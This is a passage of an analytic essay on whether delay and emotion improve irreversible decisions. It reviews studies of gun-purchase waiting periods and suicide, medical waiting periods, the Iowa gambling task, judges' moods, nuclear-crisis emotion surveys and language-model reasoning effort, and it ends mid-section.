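However, the answers in these figures are grouped by how rushed people said they felt. The experimenters assigned the time limits at random, but a hard question makes any limit feel short, so some of the difference probably comes from how hard the questions were. The chess records have the same problem. The participants were also finding new facts, not only thinking, so the experiment is closer to ordering another test than to rereading a file.

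The effect of time pressure on how people decide is clearer. According to Spiliopoulos and Ortmann, people who are short of time gather less information, go through it faster, look at fewer features of each option and rely more on their prior beliefs. In the experiments they review, people under time pressure relied more on stereotypes when judging defendants, and showed more racial bias when judging whether a suspect was holding a weapon. A judge with two minutes for a file may therefore base the decision less on the defendant, and more on people the judge thinks are like him, than a judge with twenty minutes would.

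### Waiting periods for guns

If a waiting period works, it is mainly because a feeling or intention fades before the person can act on it. The best evidence comes from American laws that make handgun buyers wait several days before taking the gun home. Buyers can still have the gun after the wait, so if deaths fall, some people must have survived a crisis that would otherwise have killed them.

There is good reason to expect more time to help people who are considering suicide. *Age and Suicide Impulsivity* (Donohue, Cai and Ravi, 2023) cites research indicating that periods of intense suicidal thinking last only a few hours on average. Most people who survive an attempt also make a lasting recovery. Only about 10 per cent later die by suicide, according to a University of Alabama at Birmingham statement about one of the waiting-period studies.

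Researchers can't assign gun laws at random, so they compare states. Suppose that after one group of states adopts a waiting period, its rate of firearm suicide falls from 10 to 9 per 100,000 people, while the rate in other states rises from 10 to 10.5. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between the two changes, a fall of 1.5 per 100,000. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the law the rate in both groups would have changed by the same amount.

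From February 1994 to November 1998, the federal Brady Act provided a useful test by imposing a five-day wait for handgun purchases on states that did not already have adequate checks of their own. These states had not chosen the delay, so it was less likely to coincide with other local efforts to reduce violence. But the act also required background checks, which might save lives without any delay. Researchers also disagree about which states it affected. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) counts 19 states that gained a waiting period only because of the act, and classifies 16 states differently from the first major study of it.

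Luca and colleagues used every change in state law from 1970 to 2014, then looked at the Brady period separately. *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (Edwards, Nesson and colleagues, 2018) also compared states, over a shorter period. Later studies used county records. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) used records going back to 1959. Grace Arnold and Mitchell Priestley published another county study in 2025, which the data archive ICPSR summarised in *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026).

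| Study | Records used | Change in firearm suicides |
|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues | States, 1970–2014 | 7 to 11 per cent fewer |
| Edwards and colleagues | States, 1990–2013 | 2 to 5 per cent fewer |
| Donohue and colleagues | Counties, 1987–2019 | 3.3 per cent fewer |
| Arnold and Priestley, as reported by ICPSR | Counties, 1991–2019 | About 5 per cent fewer |
| Hadah and colleagues | Counties, 1959–2019 | 12 per cent fewer |

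All five studies found a fall, but the larger figures are less reliable. The estimate by Luca and colleagues did not hold up when they allowed each state to have its own long-term trend. Donohue and colleagues found a more general problem with the usual method, which sometimes compares states that adopted a law late with states that adopted it early. This distorts the result if the law's effect differs between states or grows over time. On their own data, the usual method gave a fall of 7 per cent, and a method that avoids those comparisons gave 3.3 per cent. The smaller overall figure is only weakly significant.

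Arnold and Priestley's design is perhaps the most persuasive. As Healthcare Economist's *Do Gun-Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?* (2025) explains, they used changes in the law and each county's distance from the nearest state without a waiting period. The reduction in suicides was largest in counties at least 50 miles from such a state, where buyers would have to travel far to avoid the delay. If an unrelated change in the state had reduced suicides, the reduction would be less likely to depend on distance from the border. Arnold and Priestley also controlled for other state gun laws.

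The largest estimate, from Hadah and colleagues, needs the most caution. They found that suicides by means other than guns also fell among men, white people and people over 55 after states adopted waiting periods, and rose 12.6 per cent overall after states repealed them. A delay in getting a gun does not obviously explain either change. They acknowledge that states may have introduced other helpful policies at the same time, and warn that their estimates for some groups are very uncertain. Some of the estimates can't be right as they stand. For people aged 55 and over, they estimate that each extra day of waiting prevents 5.63 firearm suicides per 100,000, which means a five-day wait would prevent about 28, more than the average of 24.99 that occur.

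The true fall seems most likely to be between 2 and 5 per cent. Psychiatric News' *Requiring handgun permits waiting periods and licenses for concealed carry* reports a newer study that associated waiting periods with a 13 per cent lower rate, but the states that adopt several gun laws probably differ in other ways too. A waiting period can affect only people who do not already have a gun and try to buy one during a crisis, so a small overall fall could reflect a large effect on this group. Nobody knows what proportion of these deaths follow such purchases, but if it were 1 in 10, a 4 per cent overall fall would mean that the delay had saved 40 per cent of the people it could reach.

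Most people whom the delay stopped do not seem to have killed themselves by another method. Neither Edwards and colleagues nor Donohue and colleagues found a significant rise in suicides by other methods, though Luca and colleagues found signs of partial substitution in some of their analyses. Arnold and Priestley's figures also suggest that most people did not switch methods. Firearms account for slightly more than half of American suicides, so a 5 per cent fall in firearm suicides with no substitution would reduce total suicides by a little over 2.5 per cent. Arnold and Priestley found that the total fell by about 2 per cent.

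### Homicide and age

Luca and colleagues found that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17 per cent, both over their whole study period and in the Brady years, but Edwards and colleagues found no significant change. The studies cover different periods, but this can't fully explain the disagreement, because both include the Brady years.

Edwards and colleagues give a good reason to doubt a large effect. Most criminals say they got their guns by theft, from friends or relatives, or in private sales, so a delay at a licensed dealer would not affect them. American homicide rates also changed rapidly in the 1990s, at different speeds in different places. Luca and colleagues control for income, poverty, alcohol and the age of the population, but say they could not account for every change in policing or drug use.

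A waiting period might still prevent some homicides by discouraging people from buying guns at all. Koenig and Schindler (2018), in *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership and Homicides*, studied a six-month nationwide rise in demand for guns that began in late 2012. Handgun sales rose less in states that delayed handgun purchases, and homicide rates there were 3 per cent lower than in states that allowed immediate purchase. This is more believable than 17 per cent, but it may have little to do with anger fading. Someone who doesn't buy a gun because he would have to come back next week may simply not have wanted it very much. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*, which reviews the laws, describes the evidence on homicide as limited, and that still seems right.

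Studies of handgun purchase delays also disagree about which age groups benefit. The first major study of the Brady Act, Ludwig and Cook's *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act*, found a significant fall in firearm suicides only among people aged 55 and over. Donohue and colleagues found that the rate fell by 6.1 per cent among people aged 21 to 34, but by less than 3 per cent, which was not significant, in each older group. They conclude that younger people act more on impulse. Older people are also more likely to own a gun already, which would make a delay less useful to them, but NBER's summary of the study, *Impulsivity, Firearm Purchase Delay Laws, and Suicides* (2024), reports that the pattern remained after the researchers accounted for gun ownership.

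Hadah and colleagues report a fall of 40 per cent among people aged 55 and over, which would support the older result. But the estimate is not statistically significant (p = 0.18). If the laws had no effect, a result at least this large would appear by chance almost one time in five. Firearm suicides in this age group also fell by 5.1 per cent when states repealed their waiting periods, although they should have risen if the laws had been preventing them. The result for young adults is better supported, but the margins of error for the three age groups overlap. For now, it is safer to conclude that waiting periods prevent some suicides than to say which age groups they protect.

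### When the delay does harm

The gun studies treat the harm from waiting as small. It surely is for most buyers, but it may be serious for someone whose former partner is threatening her. Waiting periods in medicine show how large the harm can be, and how hard it is to tell whether a delay has improved a decision.

Many American states have required women to wait between counselling and an abortion, usually for one to three days. Supporters say this gives women time to reflect. In *Cooling off or Burdened?* (2021), the economist Caitlin Myers tested this claim by separating laws that impose only a wait from those that also require an extra journey. She found little evidence that the wait changed the number of abortions or births in states that allowed counselling by telephone or online. In states that required two visits in person, abortions fell by about 9 per cent, births rose by about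 1.5 per cent, and more of the remaining abortions took place in the second trimester, when they are more expensive and carry more medical risk.

If women were changing their minds because they had time to think, both kinds of law should have had an effect. Myers's results suggest that the second journey mattered more than the extra time to think. A rule can thus change what people do by making one option too expensive or difficult, without improving their decisions. Similarly, Spiliopoulos and Ortmann mention research in which a cooling-off period reduced the divorce rate, but a lower rate does not show that the couples who stayed together were right to do so.

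A short legal delay can also become a much longer one. When Utah required a 72-hour wait, Sarah Roberts and colleagues followed women after their first visit to clinics there. Among the 309 they reached three weeks later, 86 per cent had had an abortion and 8 per cent no longer wanted one. The first and second visits were eight days apart on average, because women had to find an appointment, money and time off work. Most of the women had been confident of their decision at the start. Some of the 8 per cent may have been glad of the delay, but the study had no comparison group of women who did not have to wait, so it can't show how many would have changed their minds anyway.

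Waiting periods for assisted dying can apply to people who may have only days to live. Oregon's law, which took effect in 1997, required patients to wait 15 days between two spoken requests. Since 2020, doctors have been able to waive the wait for patients likely to die before it ends. Canada introduced a ten-day reflection period in 2016 and removed it in 2021 for people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable. For people who were not near death, it set a minimum assessment period of 90 days.

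According to Health Canada's first annual report, about 15 per cent of the people who made written requests in 2019 died of other causes before they could have an assisted death, while fewer than 4 per cent withdrew their request. Some of those who died would have done so during the assessment even without a waiting period, and we do not know how many of those who withdrew changed their minds because they had to wait. But legislators have to weigh the fact that a longer wait will give a few more people the chance to change their minds and will make more of the others die in a way they had asked to avoid.

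Canada's distinction follows the theory of waiting quite closely. A single waiting period would be too short for people who may live for years or too long for people who are about to die. Someone with years left has time for new treatments, better pain relief or a change of mood, and loses a smaller share of their remaining life to a three-month delay. Someone in the last week of an illness has little left to learn and may die before ten days have passed.

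### From chess and guns to other irreversible decisions

The chess results probably carry over to decisions in which the facts are already available and someone has to work out what follows from them. A judge checking whether two witnesses contradict each other may miss a step on first impression, just as a grandmaster may when checking a line of play. More time should help most in unusual cases. But a chess position contains everything the player needs, so the player can often find the answer by thinking longer. A doctor cannot work out how much of a patient's brain will recover if the scans do not show it. Chess also has an agreed aim, whereas a family discussing life support may disagree about what would count as a good result.

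The findings on gun laws are harder to apply to other decisions. The laws help people in an acute crisis who are deciding about their own lives, and waiting a few days does most of them little harm. Judges are seldom in such a crisis, and an angry judge can usually adjourn. Doctors and judges also decide about other people, who bear most of the harm from a delay. The laws work by keeping a person away from an irreversible act until the crisis passes. A similar delay would not help an officer facing a missile warning, because the attack may arrive before the officer's fear fades. The closest parallel may be a newly injured patient's decision to refuse life-saving treatment. The patient is in shock, acting on the refusal is irreversible, and doctors can usually continue treatment for a time, though this limits the patient's right to refuse it.

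Neither kind of evidence comes from professionals making real, irreversible decisions with randomly assigned amounts of time. Researchers could come close by using past cases with known outcomes, giving doctors the early records of patients whose families continued treatment and judges the files of released defendants. Cases in which doctors withdrew treatment would not work, because those patients died whether or not the prognosis was right. One group would decide at once, and three others would decide a day later. Of those three, one would not see the file again, one would keep it for the day, and one would keep it and also receive a new test result or statement.

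The difference between the first two groups would come mainly from the chance to cool off, though people can also keep thinking about a file they no longer have. The third group would show the effect of more time with the same facts, and the fourth would show the effect of new information. The researchers should record both the number of mistakes and how bad each one was, since the championship games suggest that one can rise while the other falls.

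People working from old files would still not feel the dread of a real decision, which may be what time is supposed to calm. A court could partly remedy this by randomly assigning sentencing hearings to end with a sentence that afternoon or to break until the next morning, in cases where the law allows either and the defendant loses nothing by waiting. Other judges could then review the sentences without knowing which had followed a night's delay.

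## Does emotion inform a decision or distort it?

A judge who waits overnight before sentencing decides better only if the feelings that fade by morning were misleading him. If he felt dread because of something real in the case, he may decide worse without it. The neurologist Antonio Damasio argues that people need such feelings to choose well. His evidence comes mainly from patients who lost them through brain damage.

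### The somatic marker hypothesis

Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, keep average intelligence and memory but cannot make sensible decisions in daily life (Sun, Ueno and Narumoto, 2022, *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*). In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes one such patient who drove to the laboratory on an icy day. The patient watched another driver brake in panic and skid, then drove calmly over the same ice. The next day Damasio offered him two dates for his next visit. He listed reasons for and against each for nearly half an hour, until Damasio told him which to take.

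Damasio proposes that experience attaches bodily feelings, or "somatic markers", to situations. Someone who has suffered from a certain kind of choice feels uneasy when a similar one comes up, often before working out why, and so drops the bad option early. The feeling may come from real changes in the body, such as a faster heartbeat, or from the brain simulating those changes, which Damasio calls the "as-if" loop. A patient who lacks these markers can still reason about consequences, but no option feels better or worse than another.

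In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced a card game to test the idea, now known as the Iowa gambling task. The player starts with $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The player does not know which cards these are or when the game will end. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Twenty Years After the Iowa Gambling Task*, set out the first ten cards of each deck:

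| Deck | Payment per card | Penalties in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350 | Loses $250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | Loses $250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $50 | Gains $250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | Gains $250 |

In the Iowa group's experiments, healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while the patients kept drawing from A and B. The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Both groups reacted after they won or lost. Healthy players also began to react before they drew from a bad deck, but the patients never did. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens, 2025) reports that patients with damage to the amygdala, another region involved in emotion, did not react even to wins and losses.

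The experiment became famous for the timing of the players' reactions. In a version that Bechara and colleagues published in 1997, after about ten cards, healthy players began to sweat before risky draws. They began to avoid the bad decks before they could say what was wrong with those decks. Most could explain the game only after about 80 cards. Three of the six patients also worked out which decks were bad, but they kept choosing them.

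### What the players knew

Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the game with healthy players in 2004. The Iowa researchers had asked general questions about what was going on, whereas Maia and McClelland had players rate each deck and estimate what it would pay. They found that players who chose well could nearly always report enough to justify their choices, and often knew which decks were best before they acted on that knowledge. If so, a player may sweat because he already knows the next card is risky, and he need not have learned of the risk from sweating.

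Bechara and colleagues replied in 2005 that a somatic marker can work with or without the person's awareness, so conscious knowledge does not refute the hypothesis. They could also point out that knowledge was not enough for the three patients who understood the game and still played badly. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks feelings play no part in decisions, but it gives up the most striking part of the original result, that the body responds before the person consciously knows which choices are better.

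The patients may instead have failed because they were slow to change a learned preference. In the original game, the first eight cards of deck B each pay $100 with no penalty, so a player who draws them is $800 ahead and has good reason to prefer the deck. He must then unlearn that preference. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the bad decks lost money from the start, and their patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy players.

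Another criticism is that the decks differ in how often they lose. In deck C, a $50 penalty cancels the $50 payment, so five of the first ten cards break even, whereas five of the cards in deck A lose money. A player who simply dislikes losing would prefer C to A without any sense of which deck pays in the long run. In *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, Chiu and Lin (2007) changed the amounts so that both decks lost on five cards in ten, but kept the totals the same. Forty-eight students played this version twice. They strongly preferred B and D, the decks that seldom lose, and whether a deck made or lost money overall had no significant effect. When asked afterwards which decks they would choose for another 200 cards, they still preferred B and D.

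The original game shows the same tendency. Latibeaudiere and colleagues cite a review in which healthy people, who presumably had normal feelings, chose deck B as often as deck D in 13 of 17 studies. Deck B pays nine times and then takes $1,250, while deck D makes money overall. This matters for irreversible decisions, because a shortcut that saves a hospital an hour on most days but kills a patient once in several years would appeal to people in the same way as deck B.

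Critics have also questioned whether the bodily response guides the choice at all. Chiu and colleagues mention work by Tomb and others in which skin responses did not follow the decks' long-run value. In 2001 North and O'Carroll found that people with spinal cord injuries, who receive much less feedback from their bodies, played as well as anyone else. Defenders can answer that some signals reach the brain through the vagus nerve, which bypasses the spinal cord, or that the brain used its as-if loop. Both answers are possible, but a theory that allows the marker to be conscious or unconscious, and in the body or only in the brain, is very hard to prove wrong. The lesion studies show that people with this damage often choose badly despite normal intelligence, but not that missing feelings are the reason.

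### When fear loses money

Bechara and Damasio also worked with Baba Shiv, George Loewenstein and others on an experiment, published in 2005, that seems to point the other way. Each player started with $20 and played twenty rounds. In each round the player could keep $1 or bet it on a coin toss, and would either lose the dollar or get back $2.50. A bet returned $1.25 on average, so the best plan was to bet every time. A player who did so had only about a 13 per cent chance of finishing with less than $20.

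Fifteen patients with damage to brain regions involved in emotion bet in 84 per cent of rounds, against 58 per cent for healthy players and 61 per cent for patients with damage elsewhere. Most of the difference arose after lost bets, when healthy players bet again only 41 per cent of the time and the fifteen patients 85 per cent. The fifteen patients finished with $25.70 on average and the healthy players with $22.80. The patients were a little lucky, since betting as often as they did should have left them with about $24.20, but that is still more than the healthy players had.

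The two experiments found the same behavior, even though a different group looks more rational in each. In both, people with damage to emotional regions took more risks, and losing did less to deter them. This hurt them in the Iowa game, where the risky decks lose money, and helped them in the coin game, where the risky choice pays. The patient groups were not identical, since some patients in the coin game had damage to the amygdala or to regions that represent the state of the body. Neither game shows whether fear helps in general. Fear helps people avoid a risky option that is worse than it looks, but it also deters them from one that is better than it feels.

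Caution cost the healthy players in Shiv's game a couple of dollars. It was an error there because losses were small and there would be another round, but it is very good sense when one loss ends the game for good. Suppose a player must bet everything he has in each round, at the same odds. The average fortune still grows by a quarter every round, and after ten rounds it is more than nine times the starting amount. But only 1 player in 1,024 has anything left, and someone too frightened to bet at all would finish ahead of the other 1,023.

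Fear can also push people towards an act they cannot undo. It makes them avoid whatever frightens them, and the soldier in Arkin's argument is afraid to hold fire, so he would be inclined to shoot. A commander who fears losing his missiles to a first strike would feel the same pressure to launch them.

### Judges after football defeats

Unlike fear in the card game, which is about the cards, an incidental emotion has nothing to do with the case, so it can improve a decision only by accident. The best-known evidence that such emotions affect judges comes from Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan (2018), who compared Louisiana juvenile court decisions from 1996 to 2012 with the results of Louisiana State University's football team. In the week after the team lost a game it had been favoured to win, judges gave sentences about a month longer. Unexpected wins had no effect, and neither did losses in games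 expected to be close.

Two details make coincidence less likely. The effect came from judges with a first degree from that university, who presumably cared most about the team. It also mainly affected black defendants, which suggests that a bad mood doesn't make judges harsher to everyone equally. But a strong team seldom loses games it is expected to win, so the estimate depends on a small number of weekends, even if many defendants appeared in court after them.

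Later analyses have cast doubt on other results of this kind. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported in 2011 that Israeli parole boards granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65 per cent again after a meal. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out that the cases were not heard in random order, and that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last. Heyes and Saberian reported that American immigration judges granted fewer applications on hot days. Holger Spamann corrected errors in the data, added more cases and found no effect.

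Incidental emotion probably does influence some sentences, but less than the famous examples suggest. Even the extra month linked to football in Louisiana is small compared with the differences between judges that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe. Reducing those differences would do more to make sentences fairer than shielding judges from incidental emotion.

### Fear and anger

Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner (2001) found that they have opposite effects on how people judge risk. Fearful people thought bad events more likely and chose safer options, while angry people thought bad events less likely and took more risks. Angry people resembled happy people in their optimism. Lerner and Keltner's explanation is that fearful people see events as uncertain and out of their control, whereas angry people feel sure of what happened and able to do something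 about it.

The pattern also appeared outside the laboratory. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner, Gonzalez, Small and Fischhoff used news reports and a writing task to make some of a national sample of 973 Americans more afraid and others angrier. The fear group gave higher estimates of the risk from terrorism than the anger group did. Both groups faced the same danger, so at least one group's estimates must have moved away from the truth.

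*The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* (Post, Slovic and McDermott, 2026) applies these findings to a president deciding how to answer an attack. It reports that 89 per cent of a military sample expected to feel high levels of anger after a significant military escalation against their side, while only 29 per cent expected high levels of fear. If Lerner and Keltner are right, angry officers would tend to underestimate the risk of striking back.

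The article does not name the study behind these figures or give its sample size or question wording. The experiment it describes next, about a war with Iran, used members of the public rather than officers. The figures may come from a survey experiment on nuclear escalation that Post (2023) lists as part of his doctoral dissertation. The officers were also predicting how they would feel about an imagined attack, and they might feel differently in a real one. The percentages alone do not show that the angrier officers favoured riskier responses.

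If the prediction is even roughly right, it weakens some strategists' argument that a small nuclear strike could frighten an enemy into ending a conventional war. In *Escalating to de-escalate with nuclear weapons*, Post (2024) calls such a strike a particularly bad idea. An enemy who responds mainly with anger is more likely to retaliate than to stop.

A president's anger at an attack comes from the event he has to respond to, so it is not incidental. It may accurately reflect that the attacker has done something terrible. But it also seems to change his estimate of what the attacker will do next, even though it contains no information about that. A feeling can therefore be a fair response to one part of a decision and still be misleading about another. The president could use his anger in judging what the attacker deserves, and ask someone calmer to estimate the chance of a second attack.

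Post, Slovic and McDermott recommend time for deliberation, formal consultation and compulsory dissent. Post told the Nuclear Threat Initiative, for its *Risky Business*, that a president gains little from deciding alone when a situation is not urgent. This seems right, and consulting others has almost no downside when nobody has fired yet. When missiles may already be on their way, there may be no time for these steps.

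### Psychic numbing

An emotion can be about the right thing and still be out of proportion to it. Slovic uses "psychic numbing" to describe the failure of feeling to grow with the number of victims, and to explain the world's inaction over Rwanda. The most relevant recent experiment, reported in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 2,957 American adults in the autumn of 2024.

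Each respondent read a news story about a ground war with Iran that the United States would probably win. Most versions gave the number of American troops who would die if the war continued, from 100 to 40,000. One version gave no number and mentioned political opposition to the war instead. Respondents then chose between continuing the war and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to end it sooner. About half read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and the rest read that it would kill 2 million.

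On average, 31.6 per cent supported the strike that would kill 100,000 people and 27.6 per cent supported the one that would kill 2 million. Twenty times as many deaths reduced support by only four percentage points. Predicted American deaths had a much larger effect. Support for the smaller strike rose from 13.8 per cent when the story gave no troop losses to 50 per cent when it predicted 40,000, and support for the larger one rose from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent.

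These results fit psychic numbing but don't prove it, because the researchers compared people's choices and did not measure how much they felt. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons are always wrong will reject both strikes, and someone who wants Iran destroyed may accept both, even if neither person is numb. Better evidence comes from two versions in which the strike would save 8,000 American troops. Support was lower when it would cut deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than from 8,000 to none, as if saving the same number of lives mattered less when the total loss was larger. But people may simply have thought that a strike that left 12,000 soldiers to die was a less effective way to end the war.

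Later in the survey, everyone saw both strikes together with the ground war. Among people who had first seen only the larger strike, support for it fell from 27.6 to 5.1 per cent. Once they could compare the two, they understood that 2 million deaths were worse than 100,000. But total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40 per cent, because 169 people who had preferred the ground war now chose the smaller strike. One wrote that it was "kind of like a bargain". Among those who had first seen the smaller strike, adding the larger one hardly changed total support, which went from 31.6 to 32.2 per cent.

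Some accounts of the study make it sound more alarming than it is. Post, Slovic and McDermott stress that 37.4 per cent of respondents changed their preference when the smaller strike became available. That figure covers only respondents who had first seen the larger strike, and it includes 259 who merely moved from the larger strike to the smaller. The 169 who newly accepted a nuclear attack were about 14 per cent of those who had first seen the larger strike. About 70 per cent of all choices were for continuing the ground war, although NTI describes the smaller strike as the most common choice in every version.

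Slovic and colleagues recommend that any list of nuclear options include genuine non-nuclear ones. This is sensible, but their experiment suggests it will not be enough, because the ground war was on the list throughout and participants still moved to the smaller bomb. A president might do better to decide first whether to use a nuclear weapon at all, and only then consider the different strikes.

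The wider evidence on numbing is mixed. In an experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), people who had earned $5 gave an average of $2.38 to help Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, but only $1.14 when they read statistics about millions of hungry people. Those who read both gave $1.43. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment with about a thousand people and found no advantage for the single victim. Lee and Feeley's 2016 review of earlier experiments had found a very small advantage, with an average correlation of 0.05.

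The finding that people respond too little to large numbers has held up better. In a survey by William Desvousges and colleagues in the early 1990s, people said they would pay $80 on average to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Many later surveys have found that people offer more for larger numbers, but usually far less than in proportion. There is therefore reason to doubt that a commander would feel much more horror at 2 million deaths than at 100,000. The idea that a photograph of one victim would correct this has much weaker support.

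### Anticipated regret

People also consider how they might feel later. Regret theory, which David Bell and the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed separately in 1982, assumes that people care how an outcome compares with what they would have had if they had chosen differently. A doctor who imagines learning that a patient would have recovered under a different decision may look at the scan again, and in that case anticipating regret is useful.

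Anticipated regret can bias a choice, because most people expect to blame themselves more for harm they cause than for harm they allow. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1990) asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. Many would not accept a vaccine that carried a much smaller risk of death. People also tend to overestimate how much regret they will feel. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues found in 2004 that passengers who had just missed a train felt less regret than others expected to feel if they missed one.

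Regret after an irreversible choice may be different. Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) interviewed American and French parents whose babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents, who had made the decision themselves, showed more lingering guilt and anger than the French parents, whose doctors had made it. The study was small, and the countries differ in many ways. But a family that foresees this guilt may continue a hopeless treatment, or ask the doctors to choose, for reasons that have little to do with the patient's chances.

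### When a feeling is evidence about the choice

The clearest case of an informative feeling comes from family doctors in Belgium. Ann Van den Bruel and colleagues (2012) studied 3,369 children whose illness did not seem serious when a doctor examined them. Six turned out to have a serious infection. The doctors had recorded whether they felt that something was wrong despite the examination. They had this feeling for 46 children, including two of the six. So about 4 per cent of the children who made the doctors uneasy had a serious infection, compared with about 0.1 per cent of the rest.

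The doctor's feeling deserved attention because it was a response to the child being examined, and because family doctors see many sick children and usually find out which ones got worse. Klein and Kahneman set much the same conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. A trial judge's dread is also a response to the case, but judges rarely learn whether a sentence was right, so their dread has had little chance to become accurate. If feelings about particular defendants led the New York bail judges to depart from their usual practice, those feelings were mostly not worth following.

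How far to follow a feeling also depends on the action it prompts. The Belgian doctors would have raised 44 false alarms to catch two sick children. That is acceptable if an alarm means a second examination, but not if it means dangerous surgery. Unease can therefore be a good reason to stop and look again even when it is far too unreliable to settle the matter. A strong urge to do something irreversible deserves more suspicion, especially when the person is angry, because acting on it removes the chance to find out whether the feeling was right. Petrov's gut feeling was easier to trust than an equally strong feeling that the missiles were real would have been, because it led him to hold back.

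None of these studies measured emotion in people making real, irreversible choices. The Iowa players lost play money, the Louisiana researchers inferred judges' moods from football scores, and the survey respondents considered a hypothetical war. The Belgian doctors were treating real patients, but they recorded their hunches about illness rather than any dread of what they were about to do.

Bail hearings would be a practical place to start. Judges could rate their unease about each defendant just before deciding, while wearing a skin conductance sensor. Researchers could then compare released defendants whom a program rates as equally risky, and check whether those who had made the judge uneasy missed court more often. If they did, the unease reflected information missing from the program's estimate. A study in intensive care would come closer to testing an irreversible choice. Doctors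 could record their dread and their prognosis when they first discuss ending life support. Researchers could then follow the patients whose treatment continued, since only those patients' outcomes can show whether the dread was justified.

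## Do language models deliberate, and does anything in them work like emotion?

A doctor can say how long she thought about a case and how uneasy it made her. Researchers measure a language model's thinking by counting the words it writes before it answers. They have also found patterns inside one model that affect its choices in somewhat the way emotions affect people's choices.

### Reasoning time

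A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so it can't do much work on a hard question if it has to answer in its first few words. Developers therefore train models to write out their reasoning first, and a model that writes more reasoning spends more time on the question before it answers. The model chooses each token based on the text so far, so it can use its written reasoning like scratch paper, to keep a partial result or correct a mistake.

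Users can often choose how much reasoning a model does. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about computer chips, OpenAI's reasoning models offer effort levels from "none" to "max". The effort level is roughly like the time a person is allowed for a decision, and the number of tokens the model writes is like the time the person takes.

Models do not always spend this time as people would. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that changing the effort level of two open models did not alter how closely their token use matched human effort. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) describes a test in which people and models look for an object that differs from its neighbours in a combination of features. People take about 9 milliseconds longer for each extra object if the target is there and 26 if it is not, because they have to check everything before they can be sure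 it is absent. GPT-5.5, by contrast, wrote about 5 more tokens per extra object when the target was there and 3 when it was not. This did little harm in the test, since the strongest models were right 98 per cent of the time even with 32 objects. But someone who relies on a model to confirm that a file contains nothing alarming should not assume that the model has searched as a careful person would.

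### When more reasoning improves the answer

Several studies ran the same model at different effort levels. *CaveBench* (2026) used six-step questions about pictures of physical apparatus, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used puzzles that require close looking, and *CLASHarness* (2026) used computer tasks in which agents come into conflict. *Exstill* reports DeepSeek's own figures for ordinary reasoning tests.

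| Model | Test | Lower effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Eight reasoning tests | 67.1% right | 76.3% right |
| Sol | *CaveBench* | 59.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | *An Exam for Active Observers* | 2.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemini | *CaveBench* | 15.5% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | *CLASHarness* | 13.5% | 3.0% |

More reasoning usually helps, but it can take many more tokens. DeepSeek's model wrote about 2.5 times as many tokens to gain its nine extra points. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of judgment in scientific experiments, the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply as they reasoned more, but the Opus model needed 14 to 23 times as many tokens as OpenAI's Astra to match Astra's default performance. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not improve with more reasoning.

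*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports sharply diminishing returns beyond a moderate level of reasoning in every model family it covers, and two cases in which the maximum level lowered accuracy. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports that Kimi-K3 did not always succeed more often at higher levels. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) showed that longer reasoning can make answers worse on tasks built to expose this weakness, though not on standard arithmetic.

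Sunde and colleagues could not tell from the chess records whether thinking longer ever made a player choose a worse move, because nobody assigned the thinking times. Researchers can test this in language models because they set the effort level and can repeat the same questions. Gemini's score fell from 15.5 to 8 per cent on the same 200 questions at a higher effort level, so the difficulty of the questions cannot explain the drop. Some models do overthink, although smaller differences in these studies may be due to chance. *CaveBench* reports that Sol's score on one kind of apparatus fell from 70 to 50 per cent, but there were only ten questions of each kind, so the drop amounts to two answers.

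*CLASHarness* also reproduces the misleading pattern from chess. Across its ten models, those that wrote more reasoning per round tended to succeed less often, but this doesn't show that reasoning does harm. When the researchers raised each model's effort level separately, five improved, four stayed about the same and only Gemini 3.5 Flash got worse. In 92 per cent of its failures, that model repeated itself until it ran out of steps, in effect planning until it had no time left to act.

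### What a model can gain by waiting

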